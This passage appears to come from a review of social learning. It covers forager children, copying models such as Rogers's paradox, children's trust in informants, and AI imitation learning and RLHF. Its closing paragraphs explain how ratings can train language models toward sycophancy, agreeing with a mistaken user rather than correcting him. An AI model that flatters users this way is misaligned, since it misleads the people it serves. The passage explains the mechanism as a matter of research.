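| Infancy | To handle tools, while adults take them along on foraging trips | Parents |
| Early and middle childhood | To gather plants, trap and hunt small animals, and make simple tools | Other children in mixed-age groups |
| Adolescence | To hunt large animals and make complex tools | Parents, other skilled adults and peers |

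The age at which children learn a skill varies with the skill and the society. By the age of two, Batek children in Malaysia are learning how their people classify the natural world. Chabu boys in Ethiopia start learning to hunt with spears between nine and twelve, and they choose their own teachers. Parents mostly teach children of their own sex. The review emphasises Africa, as about a third of the publications concern just two African peoples, the Aka and the San. Many of the older accounts describe only what the observer happened to notice.

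In *Development of social learning and play in BaYaka hunter-gatherers of Congo*, Salali, Chaudhary and colleagues (2019) measured how children learnt by filming 40 of them, aged about one to fourteen, in three forest camps. They analysed 5.7 hours of recordings and logged each instance of learning or play under one type.

| Type of learning | Entries | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Practising in play | 283 | 33 |
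| Practising without a model | 91 | 16 |
| Observing | 55 | 16 |
| Receiving teaching | 27 | 6 |
| Imitating | 21 | 4 |

Play accounted for 59 per cent of the entries and teaching for less than 6 per cent. The odds that an entry was imitation fell by 47 per cent with each year of age, while the odds that it was play rose by 42 per cent. Teaching was mostly about how to behave. Two cases in which an adult supervised a young person sharing out meat made up 41 per cent of all the teaching entries.

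These figures depend heavily on how the researchers counted. They classed all play as practice unless it involved teaching or imitation, and did not test whether the children got better at anything. Nearly all the play entries came from nine occasions, because one occasion could produce many entries. Seven boys playing together, for example, produced at least seven. Salali and colleagues acknowledge that they filmed when the opportunity arose rather than on a fixed schedule. The recordings show that BaYaka children play at adult activities, but not how much of their learning comes from play.

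The researchers measured time more systematically by noting every hour what each person in camp was doing. They had these records for 96 people under 25. Boys aged five to twelve spent about a third of their time in camp playing. Girls played less from about age five, when they began to spend more time on childcare and household work. Girls also joined women on foraging trips from early childhood, while boys did not go on night hunts with the men until adolescence.

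Salali and colleagues suggest that an unskilled hunter is more of a nuisance than an unskilled gatherer, because he frightens the animals away. In one recording, boys with a median age of nearly thirteen used hollow sticks as pipes to hunt an insect. Such play may therefore fill the years before men are willing to take them hunting. Their games fit the prediction that play follows local adult work, but children can also imitate familiar scenes without learning much from it.

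### Who teaches whom?

Adults in these societies credit older relatives more than the playgroup with teaching them to find and prepare food. For *The Life History of Learning Subsistence Skills among Hadza and BaYaka Foragers*, Lew-Levy, Ringen and colleagues (2021) interviewed 88 Hadza in Tanzania and 70 BaYaka, aged from six to 65, about how they had learnt these skills. The interviewees credited parents or grandparents with over 94 per cent of what they had learnt from others, and people of their own generation with only about one per cent. By the age of 14, they had completed an estimated 74 per cent of the learning for a typical task, though the plausible range runs from 39 to 96 per cent.

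In *Who teaches children to forage?*, Lew-Levy, Kissler and colleagues (2020) got a quite different result when they watched children in the same two societies go about their day and recorded who taught whom. Other children did about 75 per cent of the teaching, according to *Where innovations flourish*, even though adults were within sight or hearing for 57 to 69 per cent of the time.

Some of this difference probably comes from the interviews. The researchers asked about adult skills, and people tend to name whoever is supposed to teach them, such as a father. If someone named both a father and an uncle, the researchers counted only the father. When an older cousin showed them how to dig, people may also remember it as a game rather than a lesson. But the observations counted acts of teaching, not what anyone learnt from them. A single demonstration from a father could matter more than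 a dozen corrections from a cousin, so neither method shows who contributes most.

The two societies also differ from each other. Most BaYaka said they had learnt by being taught, while most Hadza said they had learnt by watching. BaYaka parents consider teaching one of their duties. Hadza parents see themselves less as teachers, but they make small working bows and digging sticks and encourage children to use them. Hadza children regularly collect a quarter to a half of the calories they need each day, while BaYaka children bring back little food.

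### From a toy bow to the hunt

Learning to hunt with a bow shows how these influences combine. No study has followed the same boys from their first bow to their success as adult hunters, so this account draws on several peoples. San mothers in southern Africa give their sons a bow and arrows at two or three, before the boys can use them properly, according to the 2017 review by Lew-Levy and colleagues. At this age children mostly watch. Efe children in central Africa, for example, spend about a quarter of their time at two and three watching others work.

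San boys make their own bows by the age of four or five. They copy older boys, who correct their mistakes and sometimes finish a bow that a younger child is struggling with. Among the Gidra of Papua New Guinea, parents instead give the child a small, well-made bow and expect him to work out from it how to make another. This would be emulation. Gidra boys do not make good bows until about fourteen.

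Children play at hunting. A San woman named Nisa recalled following tracks with her friends and shooting make-believe arrows at the animals they found. They then hung leaves on a stick, pretended the leaves were meat and carried them back to the village. Boys in several societies also hold target contests.

San boys also shoot real birds and lizards with the same small bows, which makes it hard to say whether they are playing. A boy who eats the lizard has achieved the usual purpose of hunting, so by Burghardt's criteria he is working, even if he thinks of it as a game. Some anthropologists therefore argue that researchers should not separate work from play in these societies. Mikea children in Madagascar, for example, dig up tubers and then throw them at one another.

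Large animals are harder to hunt. Adolescents go out with fathers, uncles and other experienced men, who point out signs and explain what animals do. Even the BaYaka, who are generally reluctant to interfere with the young, make an effort to teach this. Lew-Levy, Bombjaková and colleagues (2022) report in *Costly teaching contributes to the acquisition of spear hunting skill* that adolescents learn to hunt with spears partly through teaching that requires some sacrifice from the teacher.

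Hunters keep improving long after childhood. Gidra men aged 35 to 45 are four times as successful as teenagers and young adults, and strength doesn't explain the difference. Aim probably doesn't either, since differences in success among older Gidra boys seem to come from what they know about the forest rather than how well they shoot.

In an archery contest that researchers organised among the Hadza, adolescents from a boarding school shot as accurately as those who had stayed at home, despite having practised less. Either learning to aim takes much less than a whole childhood, or the pupils had practised enough before they went to school and during the holidays. In both cases, more play with a bow seems to add little accuracy. Boys probably gain basic skills and an interest in hunting from playgroups, but learn most of what makes a good hunter on real hunts.

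### Does pretending help children develop?

Children who pretend a lot, for instance by feeding a doll or playing hunters, often do well on tests of language and of understanding other people. *The Impact of Pretend Play on Children's Development*, a 2013 review by Angeline Lillard and colleagues, distinguishes three explanations. Pretending may be essential to development. It may be one of several ways to gain the same abilities, so a child who seldom pretends can gain them through conversation or stories instead. Or it may only accompany development, for example because talkative children find it easier to invent a game with others.

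A correlation between pretending and ability is compatible with all three explanations. Experiments can help tell them apart, but Lillard and colleagues found that many were small, didn't assign children at random, or gave the pretend group more attention from adults. In others, the experimenter who tested the children knew which children had been playing.

Research on creativity shows how much it can matter whether the tester knows which children have played. In 1973, Jeffrey Dansky and Irwin Silverman reported that preschoolers who had just played freely with everyday objects thought of more unusual uses for them than children who had copied an adult or done some colouring. Peter Smith and Susan Whitney repeated the experiment in 1987 with a tester who did not know what each child had done beforehand, and the advantage disappeared. The first experimenters may have unintentionally encouraged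 the children who had played.

Lillard and colleagues concluded that the evidence did not support strong claims that pretending is uniquely important. They thought the evidence that it helps creativity and problem solving was weak, and the evidence on language and emotional control was inconclusive. The experiments they reviewed were also too poor to show that pretending has no effect.

Later trials have been more careful. In 2016, Rachel Thibodeau and colleagues randomly assigned 110 three- to five-year-olds to spend five weeks on fantasy games, other play or their normal classes. The children who played the fantasy games improved on tests of executive function, the abilities used to hold information in mind and control attention. In 2018, Thalia Goldstein and Matthew Lerner compared eight weeks of dramatic pretend games with block building and story time in 97 four-year-olds from low-income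 families. The pretend games improved the children's control of their emotions.

The other groups also had organised activities, so extra attention is a less likely explanation than in the older experiments. The trials make it more plausible that pretending can cause some improvement. But adults led the games and chose them for their likely benefits, so the games differed from what children do on their own. A few weeks of games also can't show that pretending is necessary. Both the trials and the weakness of the earlier evidence are consistent with pretending being one route among several.

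In foraging and farming societies, children play less at a task such as pounding grain as they begin to do it for real. The play may be practice that they no longer need, or the work may leave them less time to play. Jessica Taggart, Megan Heise and Lillard reported in 2018 that American preschoolers mostly prefer real activities to pretend ones. Some pretending may therefore be a substitute for work that children are not yet allowed to do, as play-hunting seems to be for BaYaka boys.

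## When copying others pays

A boy who copies how an older boy holds a bow avoids a good deal of trial and error if the older boy holds it well. But copiers also take over mistakes and habits that no longer work. In 1988, the anthropologist Alan Rogers used a simple model to show that a population that includes copiers may do no better than one without any.

### Rogers's paradox

Suppose that in each generation one behaviour is best, and knowing it is worth 1. An animal can always find it alone but loses 0.4 in doing so, which leaves 0.6. A copier avoids this loss and does what a randomly chosen member of the previous generation did. But in each generation there is a probability of 0.1 that the environment changes, which makes everything the previous generation did worthless.

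Let *p* be the share of copiers and *q* the probability that a copier is right. A copier is right only if the environment has stayed the same and its model was right. The model was either a lone learner, who is always right, or another copier, who is right with probability *q*. So

*q* = 0.9 × [(1 − *p*) + *pq*]

which rearranges to

*q* = 0.9(1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − 0.9*p*)

Since copying is free and being right is worth 1, *q* is also a copier's average payoff.

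| Share of copiers | Copier's payoff | Lone learner's payoff | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| 83% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 95% | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.32 |

If animals with higher payoffs have more young, and the young inherit their parents' way of learning, copiers will increase as long as their payoff is above 0.6. Setting *q* to 0.6 gives *p* = 0.83. At that point the average payoff is 0.6, the same as if nobody copied, a result known as Rogers's paradox. The population would do best with slightly more than half its members copying, but copiers would still have a higher payoff than lone learners, so copying would spread until the gain had disappeared.

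The tutorial *Model 18*, which sets out a more general version of the model, compares copiers to birds that scrounge food others have found. The number of scroungers a population can support depends on how hard the food is to find. If finding the best behaviour reduced an individual's payoff by 0.2 instead of 0.4, copying would stop spreading once 56 per cent of the population were copiers. If the environment never changed, nearly everyone would end up copying and getting a payoff of 1.

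Economists' models predict similar free riding among people who can watch each other try things out. *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* (2026) reports that some experiments found people exploring less in groups, but that the evidence is mixed.

### Ways out of the paradox

Rogers's copiers never check what they have copied. Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical social learning*, proposed a learner that copies first and searches alone only if the copied behaviour turns out to be wrong. Assume for now that checking is free. In the population with 83 per cent copiers, a copied behaviour is right 60 per cent of the time, so the first critical learner would earn

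0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.84

while everyone else earns 0.6. Critical learners would therefore spread. Once all the animals learnt this way, every one of them would end up knowing the best behaviour, and the next generation would copy the right thing unless the environment had changed. The average payoff would then be

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96

A blind copier in this population would earn only 0.9, so blind copying could not return.

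In practice, an animal has to spend time or risk eating something harmful to find out whether a copied behaviour works. If the loss from checking exceeds 0.06 in this example, some blind copiers can persist by relying on the critical learners' checking. If it exceeds 0.24, critical learners lose their advantage and the average falls back to 0.6. Enquist and colleagues found that critical learning also fails if copying is very inaccurate or the environment changes too much.

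Another solution, studied in *Rogers' paradox recast and resolved*, is to try learning alone first and copy only if that fails. This can help when learning alone often fails, but not in the example, where lone learners always succeed. The paper also shows that the paradox does not always hold when the model includes where individuals live.

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson argued in 1995 that copying raises the average payoff if it makes learning alone easier or more accurate. Suppose even an outdated behaviour gives a copier a head start, so that working out the best behaviour takes 0.2 off its payoff instead of 0.4. An animal that copies and then improves on what it copied would have a payoff of 0.8. Blind copiers could still join the population, but only until their payoff was also 0.8.

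*Model 18* suggests that people should copy mostly when young and experiment more later, and mentions children's overimitation (copying needless steps) as evidence. That evidence is doubtful because adults overimitate even more than children do, as Gelpi and Buchsbaum (2022) point out in *Children as cultural explorers*. Berl and Hewlett found the same among the Aka.

### A tournament of learning strategies

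Models like these compare a few simple strategies chosen in advance. Rendell, Boyd and colleagues (2010), in *Why Copy Others?*, instead offered €10,000 to whoever could design the most successful strategy. They received 104 entries, mostly from academics, though two pupils from a London school came tenth.

The entries controlled simulated agents that lived in populations of 100. There were 100 possible behaviours, most of which paid little and a few of which paid a lot, and the payoffs changed from time to time. In each round, an agent made one of three moves:

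- Innovate: it learnt a new behaviour at random and exactly what it paid.
- Observe: it saw what another agent was doing and roughly what that paid, sometimes mistaking one behaviour for another.
- Exploit: it performed a behaviour it already knew and received the payoff.

An agent earned nothing while it was learning, and both methods of learning took the same amount of time. Agents lived for 50 rounds on average. Those with higher average payoffs were more likely to reproduce, and their offspring usually inherited their strategy. The entries first competed in pairs, and then the best ten all competed together under many different conditions. An entry's score was its average share of the population in the last quarter of each simulation.

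The winner was *discountmachine*, by Daniel Cownden and Timothy Lillicrap. When it learnt, it almost always observed. It also trusted old information less. If *w* is the payoff the agent remembers from *i* rounds ago, *m* the estimated average payoff of all behaviours and *c* the estimated probability that a payoff changes in any one round, then

expected payoff = *w*(1 − *c*)ⁱ + *m*[1 − (1 − *c*)ⁱ]

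Suppose an agent learnt seven rounds ago that a behaviour had a payoff of 10, the average payoff is 2, and each payoff has a 10 per cent chance of changing each round. The agent should now expect a payoff of about 5.8. Such estimates helped the agent decide when to stop using what it knew and learn something else. Successful entries generally spent little time learning, and did most of it just after payoffs dropped.

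Rendell and colleagues had not expected copying to do so well in their tournament, particularly since agents learned nothing from 53 per cent of their observations in the first stage, mostly because they already knew the behaviour they saw. Yet when the researchers reprogrammed the winning strategy to learn only by innovating, it came last among the ten finalists.

Copying did well because the agents being watched had already chosen which of their known behaviours to perform. If the average payoff is 1, an agent that innovates by finding a behaviour at random can expect a payoff of 1. With payoffs distributed as in the tournament, the better of two known behaviours has an expected payoff of 1 + ½ = 1.5, and the best of five has an expected payoff of 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + ⅕, or about 2.3. An agent that copies someone performing the best of five known behaviours can therefore expect more than twice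 as much as one that innovates. The copier doesn't need to judge the behaviour, because the agent it copies has already done so. In modified simulations that removed this filtering, copying did poorly.

The tournament does not resolve Rogers's paradox, however. Populations made up entirely of a top-ranked strategy tended to earn less than populations made up of a lower-ranked one. Strategies that only copied won partly by using what other strategies had discovered, and when no other strategies were present, they depended on copying errors for new behavior.

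Copying was also easier in the simulation than it often is in reality. What worked for one agent worked equally well for all, whereas a strong adult's way of opening a nut may be useless to an infant. In laboratory experiments, people copy less than would benefit them most, according to *Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West*. They may be too confident in their own judgement, or used to situations where other people's solutions suit them less well.

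### Rules for when and whom to copy

Unlike animals and people, the agents in the tournament could not tell one another apart, so they could not choose whom to copy. *Social Learning Strategies*, a 2018 review by Rachel Kendal and colleagues, uses the term "social learning strategies" for rules about what, when and whom to copy. One such rule is to copy when unsure. Young apes that watch their mothers first and other companions later may be following a rule about whom to copy.

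A conformist is a learner that adopts the majority's behaviour more often than it would by copying a group member at random. If seven out of ten animals eat blue food, a learner that copies one of them at random will choose blue 70 per cent of the time. A conformist will choose it more often, say 85 per cent.

Following the majority works well if its members decided independently. If each of 11 individuals has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 75 per cent of the time. If ten of them copied the eleventh, the majority will be right only 60 per cent of the time, although their agreement looks more convincing. *Cultural diversity and wisdom of crowds are mutually beneficial and evolutionarily stable* points out that following the majority therefore becomes less reliable as more people do it.

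Copying the successful is easiest when everyone can see who is succeeding. *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* reports on contests where entrants could see each other's code and scores. Half of all entries were nearly identical to the current leader's, and fewer than 4 per cent consisted mostly of new lines. Outside such contests, it's often unclear which of a successful person's habits led to their success. Learners may also copy the old, the high-ranking or the familiar, who are easier to recognise than the competent.

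Researchers have described at least 26 such rules. *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* (2025) argues that people could acquire many of them by learning which features of others' behaviour have led to rewards, so each rule need not be a separate evolved ability. There is good evidence that animals can learn at least some rules this way. Reader (2016), in *Animal social learning*, describes bees that experimenters trained either to approach or to avoid flower colours that had earlier carried a sign of other bees. Reader expects inborn biases where mistakes are harmful or animals have little chance to learn, as with reactions to danger.

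### Whom children believe

Researchers have studied these choices most closely in preschoolers, who have to rely on others for much of what they learn. In the usual experiment, two people name familiar objects, one always correctly and the other always wrongly. They then give different names for an object the child has never seen, and the experimenter asks the child its name. Tong, Wang and Danovitch (2020), in *The role of epistemic and social characteristics in children's selective trust*, combined 51 studies of children aged three to six and found a medium-to-large preference for the more knowledgeable person.

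Children also tend to believe adults over other children. But Jaswal and Neely (2006), in *Adults Don't Always Know Best*, found that preschoolers would rather learn a new word from a child who had named things correctly than from an adult who had named them incorrectly. Age misleads them more easily when they don't know how accurate each person has been.

The influence of familiarity changes with age. In *Choosing your informant*, Corriveau and Harris (2009) compared children's trust in a familiar teacher with their trust in a stranger. Three-year-olds kept trusting the teacher whether or not she had been accurate. Four- and five-year-olds also trusted her at first, but trusted her less once she had made more mistakes than the stranger. This change was clearest among the five-year-olds. Corriveau, Kinzler and Harris (2013) found that four-year-olds believed the more accurate of two speakers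 regardless of accent, even when that speaker had been right only 75 per cent of the time.

Younger children find it harder to discount a speaker's confidence. Brosseau-Liard, Cassels and Birch (2014), in *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, showed 96 four- and five-year-olds videos of two women talking about animals. One woman sounded confident, and the other shrugged and said "I guess". Half the children knew nothing else about the women, and they sided with the confident one 59 per cent of the time. The other half had first heard the confident woman make four mistakes, such as saying that whales live in the ground, while the hesitant woman was right each time. The younger children in this group still believed the confident woman about unfamiliar animals 49 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for the older children.

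The change with age remained when Brosseau-Liard and colleagues left out all the children who could not say which woman had been accurate, so the younger children had not simply forgotten who was right. Perhaps four-year-olds do not yet know that a good record is a better guide than a confident manner, or perhaps they know it but find confidence hard to ignore. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

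Children sometimes even follow a confident person's advice when it conflicts with what they have seen for themselves. Gelpi and Buchsbaum describe an experiment in which four-year-olds heard someone recommend one of two blocks for starting a machine, and then saw the other block work more often. They chose the recommended block about half the time if the person had claimed to know, but almost never if the person had been guessing.

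Children may also consider how much a person tells them when they don't yet know that person's record. Bernard, Depierreux and Mascaro (2026), in *The Quantity-Competence Presumption*, introduced children aged four to eleven to two puppets. One said things like "a dibleur is a dibleur", which is true but useless, and the other said that a dibleur is a bird. Children preferred to learn from the second puppet, although they could not know whether it was right. They switched to the first when the second was obviously wrong. Their preference is sensible, because a speaker who only repeats the word teaches them nothing, but it would also favour a stranger who makes things up.

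In all these experiments, children heard from two people who disagreed. They may be less critical when they hear from only one. *Living in a digital ecology* reports that three- and four-year-olds trusted voice assistants and robots based on their past accuracy, but generally trusted people, even those who had been wrong.

### How bad habits survive

In Rogers's model, a behaviour can persist for several generations after it stops being useful. Just after the environment changes, all the copiers are wrong, and at the balance point they make up 83 per cent of the population. If the environment then stays the same, the share that is wrong falls slowly, to 69, 58 and then 48 per cent over the next three generations, because most copiers are copying other copiers. A false alarm can spread in the same way but much faster. *Group Coordination Catalyzes Individual and Cultural Intelligence* gives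 the example of one nervous wildebeest setting off a stampede of the whole herd.

*How copying affects the amount, evenness and persistence of cultural knowledge* (2011), a further analysis of the tournament by its organisers, found that populations that did most of their learning by copying could retain knowledge of a behaviour for hundreds of generations, but soon stopped performing it when it was no longer beneficial. The agents noticed a drop in payoff at once and could switch to another behaviour they knew. People have no such warning when the harm appears only years later, as with smoking.

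An animal may also keep to a poor habit because leaving the group would be worse. Kevin Laland and Kerry Williams reported in 1998 that they had trained some guppies to take a long route to food and others a short one, then gradually replaced them with untrained fish. Three days after the last trained fish was removed, the trained routes still strongly influenced the shoals. Fish that had swum with those trained on the long route were slower to learn to prefer the short one than fish that swam alone. But a wild guppy that leaves its shoal is easier for predators to catch, so staying with the others may be worth the longer swim.

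## How AI systems learn from demonstrations, ratings and other agents

Engineers have AI systems copy demonstrations because showing a task is often easier than defining a reward for it. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of machine learning for robots, gives the example of picking up a wet cup. Most people can do it, but few could write down how firmly to grip.

The simplest method is behavioural cloning. Suppose a person steers the simulated arm by remote control as it pushes a rod into a tube. The recording is a long list of pairs, each made up of a situation and the action the person took in it. A training procedure then adjusts the arm's policy until it predicts those actions well. The usual penalty for a bad prediction is the logarithmic loss:

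loss = −ln(probability the policy gave to the demonstrator's action)

The loss is 0.11 if the policy gave that action a probability of 90 per cent, and 2.30 if it gave only 10 per cent. Training requires no reward, and the arm does not have to move during it.

Language models learn to write in much the same way. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) treats next-word prediction as a special case of behavioural cloning. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the demonstrators are the people who wrote the training text. This takes far more examples than a child needs, although a child also has people around who respond. *Social Learning Through Interactions with Other Agents* (Hillier, Tan and Jiang, 2024) reports that the language model GPT-3 trained on over 200 billion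 tokens, while an average 12-year-old has encountered about 100 million.

Cloning is closer to imitation than to emulation, because the policy reproduces actions whether or not they serve a purpose. But the robot usually avoids the correspondence problem that an infant faces, because the recordings contain commands to its own motors.

### How small errors add up

A cloned policy can predict its demonstrator's actions almost perfectly and still fail when it acts, because its own mistakes affect which situations it encounters next. The recordings it learned from contain only situations that the demonstrator's actions led to. If a self-driving car drifts towards the verge, its camera shows a view of the road that is missing from a good driver's recordings, so its next prediction is likely to be worse.

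Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how bad this can get. Suppose a task has *T* steps, each step costs at most 1, and the policy departs from the expert's choice with an average probability of *ε* in the situations the expert reaches. Then

extra cost compared with the expert ≤ *T*²*ε*

With an error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps, the bound is 100² × 0.001 = 10. The number of steps is squared because a first mistake can happen at any step and may spoil all the steps after it. If the policy never recovers from its first mistake and every step from then on costs 1, the expected cost is about 4.9, roughly half the bound. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the expected total would be 0.1.

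Ross and colleagues' solution is to have the expert correct the learner in the situations the learner itself reaches. Their method, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), works as follows:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what it would have done in each of them.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train again and return to step 2.

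The bound then becomes

extra cost compared with the expert ≤ *uTε*

where *ε* is now the error rate in the situations the learner reaches, and *u* is a recovery factor, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. For the same numbers, the bound is 0.1 × *u*. If the expert can put any mistake right at a cost of 2, that makes 0.2. If a mistake is irreversible, as when a car goes over a cliff, *u* can be as high as 100 and the bound is 10 again.

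The two error rates can differ, however. A learner that errs once in 1,000 steps on the expert's road may err much more often after drifting onto the verge, so the expert's corrections help only if the learner can learn to handle those situations too. They did help in practice. DAgger did better than earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game, where the expert was a human, and at playing *Super Mario Bros.*, where the expert was a planning program.

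The same difficulty arises when developers train a small language model, the student, on text written by a larger one, the teacher. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* explains that if the student makes an early mistake that the teacher would never make, its writing moves further and further from the kind of text it learnt from. In on-policy distillation, the student therefore writes the text and the teacher scores every token. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the developers of the language models Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 use this method.

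Compounding error does not fully explain what goes wrong when a student model learns from a teacher model's scores of its output. According to this common explanation, the student's mistakes lead to situations in which the teacher is unreliable too, so its scores there are useless. *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026) tests this on students that carry out tasks over many steps. The teacher took over late in the task, at points where it and the untrained student disagreed most, and in every environment it did better from there than the student had. The teacher could evidently still handle these situations, so at least part of the problem must lie elsewhere, perhaps in how it scores single tokens.

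### When cloning needs no correction

The bound of *T*²*ε* takes the error rate as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, instead asked how many demonstrations a learner needs, and found that correction has much less of an advantage than researchers had thought. They assumed that the learner is able to represent the expert's policy exactly and trains with the logarithmic loss. The losses for single actions add up to the loss for the whole demonstration, so this training fits complete demonstrations rather than isolated steps. The result is

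(distance between the learner's and the expert's behaviour)² ≤ 2 ln(*N* ÷ *δ*) ÷ *n*

where *N* is the number of policies the learner can choose from, *n* the number of demonstrations and *δ* the accepted risk that the bound fails. The distance compares how often learner and expert produce each complete sequence of situations and actions. With a million possible policies, a risk of 1 per cent and 10,000 demonstrations, the right-hand side is 0.0037, whether the task has ten steps or a thousand.

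The older arithmetic still holds, so a policy that errs once in 1,000 steps and cannot recover will do badly over 100 steps. But if a learner applies one rule throughout, a longer demonstration gives it more examples of that rule, which can reduce its error rate enough to make up for the extra steps. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that cloned policies fell no further behind the expert on longer tasks, after scaling the rewards for task length. They also proved that correction by an expert cannot improve on cloning without further assumptions.

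Their own assumptions often fail, though. A small AI model cannot represent everything a large one does, and a robot that acts only on what it currently sees cannot fully copy a person who also uses memory. Rohatgi and colleagues proved that in such cases the error from next-word prediction can grow in proportion to the length of the text, even if the learner could have represented a much better policy. No method that adds up losses token by token can avoid this growth entirely, even if an expert corrects the learner.

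The expert may also be unreliable. A demonstrator that slips at random in 5 per cent of steps gives a flawless 100-step demonstration only 0.6 per cent of the time. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* that cloning such an expert well enough to match its performance without the slips takes a number of demonstrations that grows exponentially with the length of the task. If the learner can instead query the same expert at every step of its own attempts, the number of attempts it needs grows only with the square of the length. They tested this by having AI models learn to add 31 numbers from an expert that was faulty a fifth of the time. Their version of on-policy distillation did much better than cloning with this expert, and about equally well with a faultless one.

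Robots face another difficulty. A language model can choose exactly the word its demonstrator chose, but a robot that should turn a joint by 31.4 degrees will always be slightly off. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) constructed tasks in which these errors grow exponentially with the number of steps, even though the machine naturally settles down after a disturbance. In one simulation, sending the machine no commands eventually produced smaller errors than any cloned policy. Simchowitz and colleagues designed that system to be difficult, so most robots should fare better. Cloned policies did better in the simulation when they committed to several actions at a time. In theory, cloning can succeed without correction if the demonstrations are varied enough.

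*Physical AI* points out that a cloned policy's success depends on whether the demonstrations cover the situations the robot will meet, so an engineer cannot judge the policy by how well it predicts recorded actions.

### Inferring the goal behind an action

A cloned arm that learnt to push the rod in from the left will keep trying the left if somebody blocks that end of the tube. If it had inferred that the demonstrator wanted the pellet, it could try the right. Inverse reinforcement learning attempts to infer such goals by looking for a reward that would explain the demonstrator's behaviour. The learner can then train on that reward using ordinary reinforcement learning.

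Behaviour alone never settles what the reward is. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000 that if every outcome is worth nothing, all behaviour is equally good, so a reward of zero is consistent with any demonstration. Researchers therefore add assumptions, often that the demonstrator usually chooses the better action:

probability of an action is proportional to e^(*β* × value of the action)

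A demonstrator with a *β* of zero acts at random, and one with a high *β* almost always picks the best action. If one of two actions is worth 1 more than the other, a demonstrator with a *β* of 2 picks the better one 88 per cent of the time.

Like an emulator, a learner that has inferred the goal can reach it in its own way. But an emulator reproduces a result it has seen, while a learner using inverse reinforcement learning can also infer a goal that the demonstrator never reached. For example, it can infer from watching someone tug at a jammed drawer that he wants it open.

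Inferring a goal also doesn't guarantee that the learner will leave out needless steps. Suppose a demonstrator puts a rod into a useless hole before taking out some food. The learner considers two explanations equally likely: the demonstrator values only the food, or values putting the rod in the hole as well. Someone who wanted only the food might take the extra step one time in 20, while someone who valued it would always do so. After one demonstration,

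probability that only the food matters = 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 1) ≈ 0.05

This learner would overimitate, as children do, unless it had begun with a strong belief that people care only about food.

*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) describes a method closer to emulation. When two actions are equally good, an expert may choose between them out of habit. A clone has to reproduce such habits, which may take a large network, but a learner that only has to do as well as the expert just needs an estimate of how much each action is worth. The program makes this estimate without seeing any rewards. Instead, the expert supplies the actions it would take in the situations the program reaches. In simulated control tasks, the method did better than both cloning and DAgger, especially when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's. Viano and colleagues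 also proved that recordings alone are in general not enough for this kind of learning, so the learner has to act for itself and get the expert's choices in the situations that result.

### Relying on the wrong cue

Suppose a car has a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Drivers usually brake for several moments at a time, so in recordings the light is a very good predictor of whether the driver will keep braking. A cloned policy can therefore predict the driver's actions well by braking when the light is on and ignoring the pedestrian in the road. When this policy drives, it does not start to brake, because the light stays off until the car is braking.

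Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine gave this example in 2019 and called the problem causal confusion, in which a policy relies on a cue that accompanies the right action but is not the reason for it. They tested for the problem in Atari games and simulated control tasks by giving cloned policies the demonstrator's previous action as an input. This helped the policies predict the demonstrator's actions but made them perform worse when they were run on their own.

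More recordings of the same kind do not solve the problem, because the light and the braking go together in all of them. In 2019, Felipe Codevilla and colleagues found a similar fault in simulated driving. Stationary cars in the recordings mostly stayed still, for instance at red lights, so a cloned policy sometimes stopped and never set off again.

Cues can mislead animals in a similar way, as recordings of older pups' calls misled adult meerkats. A learner can discover such mistakes by acting in situations where the cue doesn't predict the right action. De Haan and colleagues had their program try policies that ignored different cues, or ask the expert about a few well-chosen situations. Both methods helped it learn which cues mattered.

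### Learning from ratings

People can often recognise a good answer that they could not have written themselves. Developers of language models therefore also train them on human ratings. Hillier and colleagues describe the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback:

1. People demonstrate good answers to a range of requests, and the developers train the AI model to predict them. This is behavioural cloning.
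2. The AI model gives several answers to each request, and people choose the ones they prefer. The developers train a second network, called the reward model, to predict these choices.
3. The developers use reinforcement learning to change the AI model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model.

The scores commonly have the following meaning:

probability that people prefer answer A to answer B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

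If the reward model scores output A one point higher than output B, it predicts that people will prefer A 73 per cent of the time. Some newer methods leave out the reward model and train the AI system directly on people's choices.

A rating conveys little information. Hillier and colleagues give the example of a pupil who adds 18 and 17 and gets 25. A teacher could explain that the pupil forgot to carry the ten, but a rating shows only that the answer was wrong or that another was better.

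Raters may also prefer an answer for reasons other than its quality. Suppose that agreeing with the user adds 1 to an answer's score, while being correct adds only 0.5 because raters often can't check the facts. If the user is mistaken, an answer that agrees with him scores higher than one that corrects him. Training then makes agreement more likely, even if nobody intended this. Researchers call this tendency to flatter and agree "sycophancy". A young cowbird learning which songs draw wing strokes from females doesn't have this problem, because the song's purpose is to please females. A rating is supposed to measure whether an answer is true and useful, but an answer can please the rater without being either.

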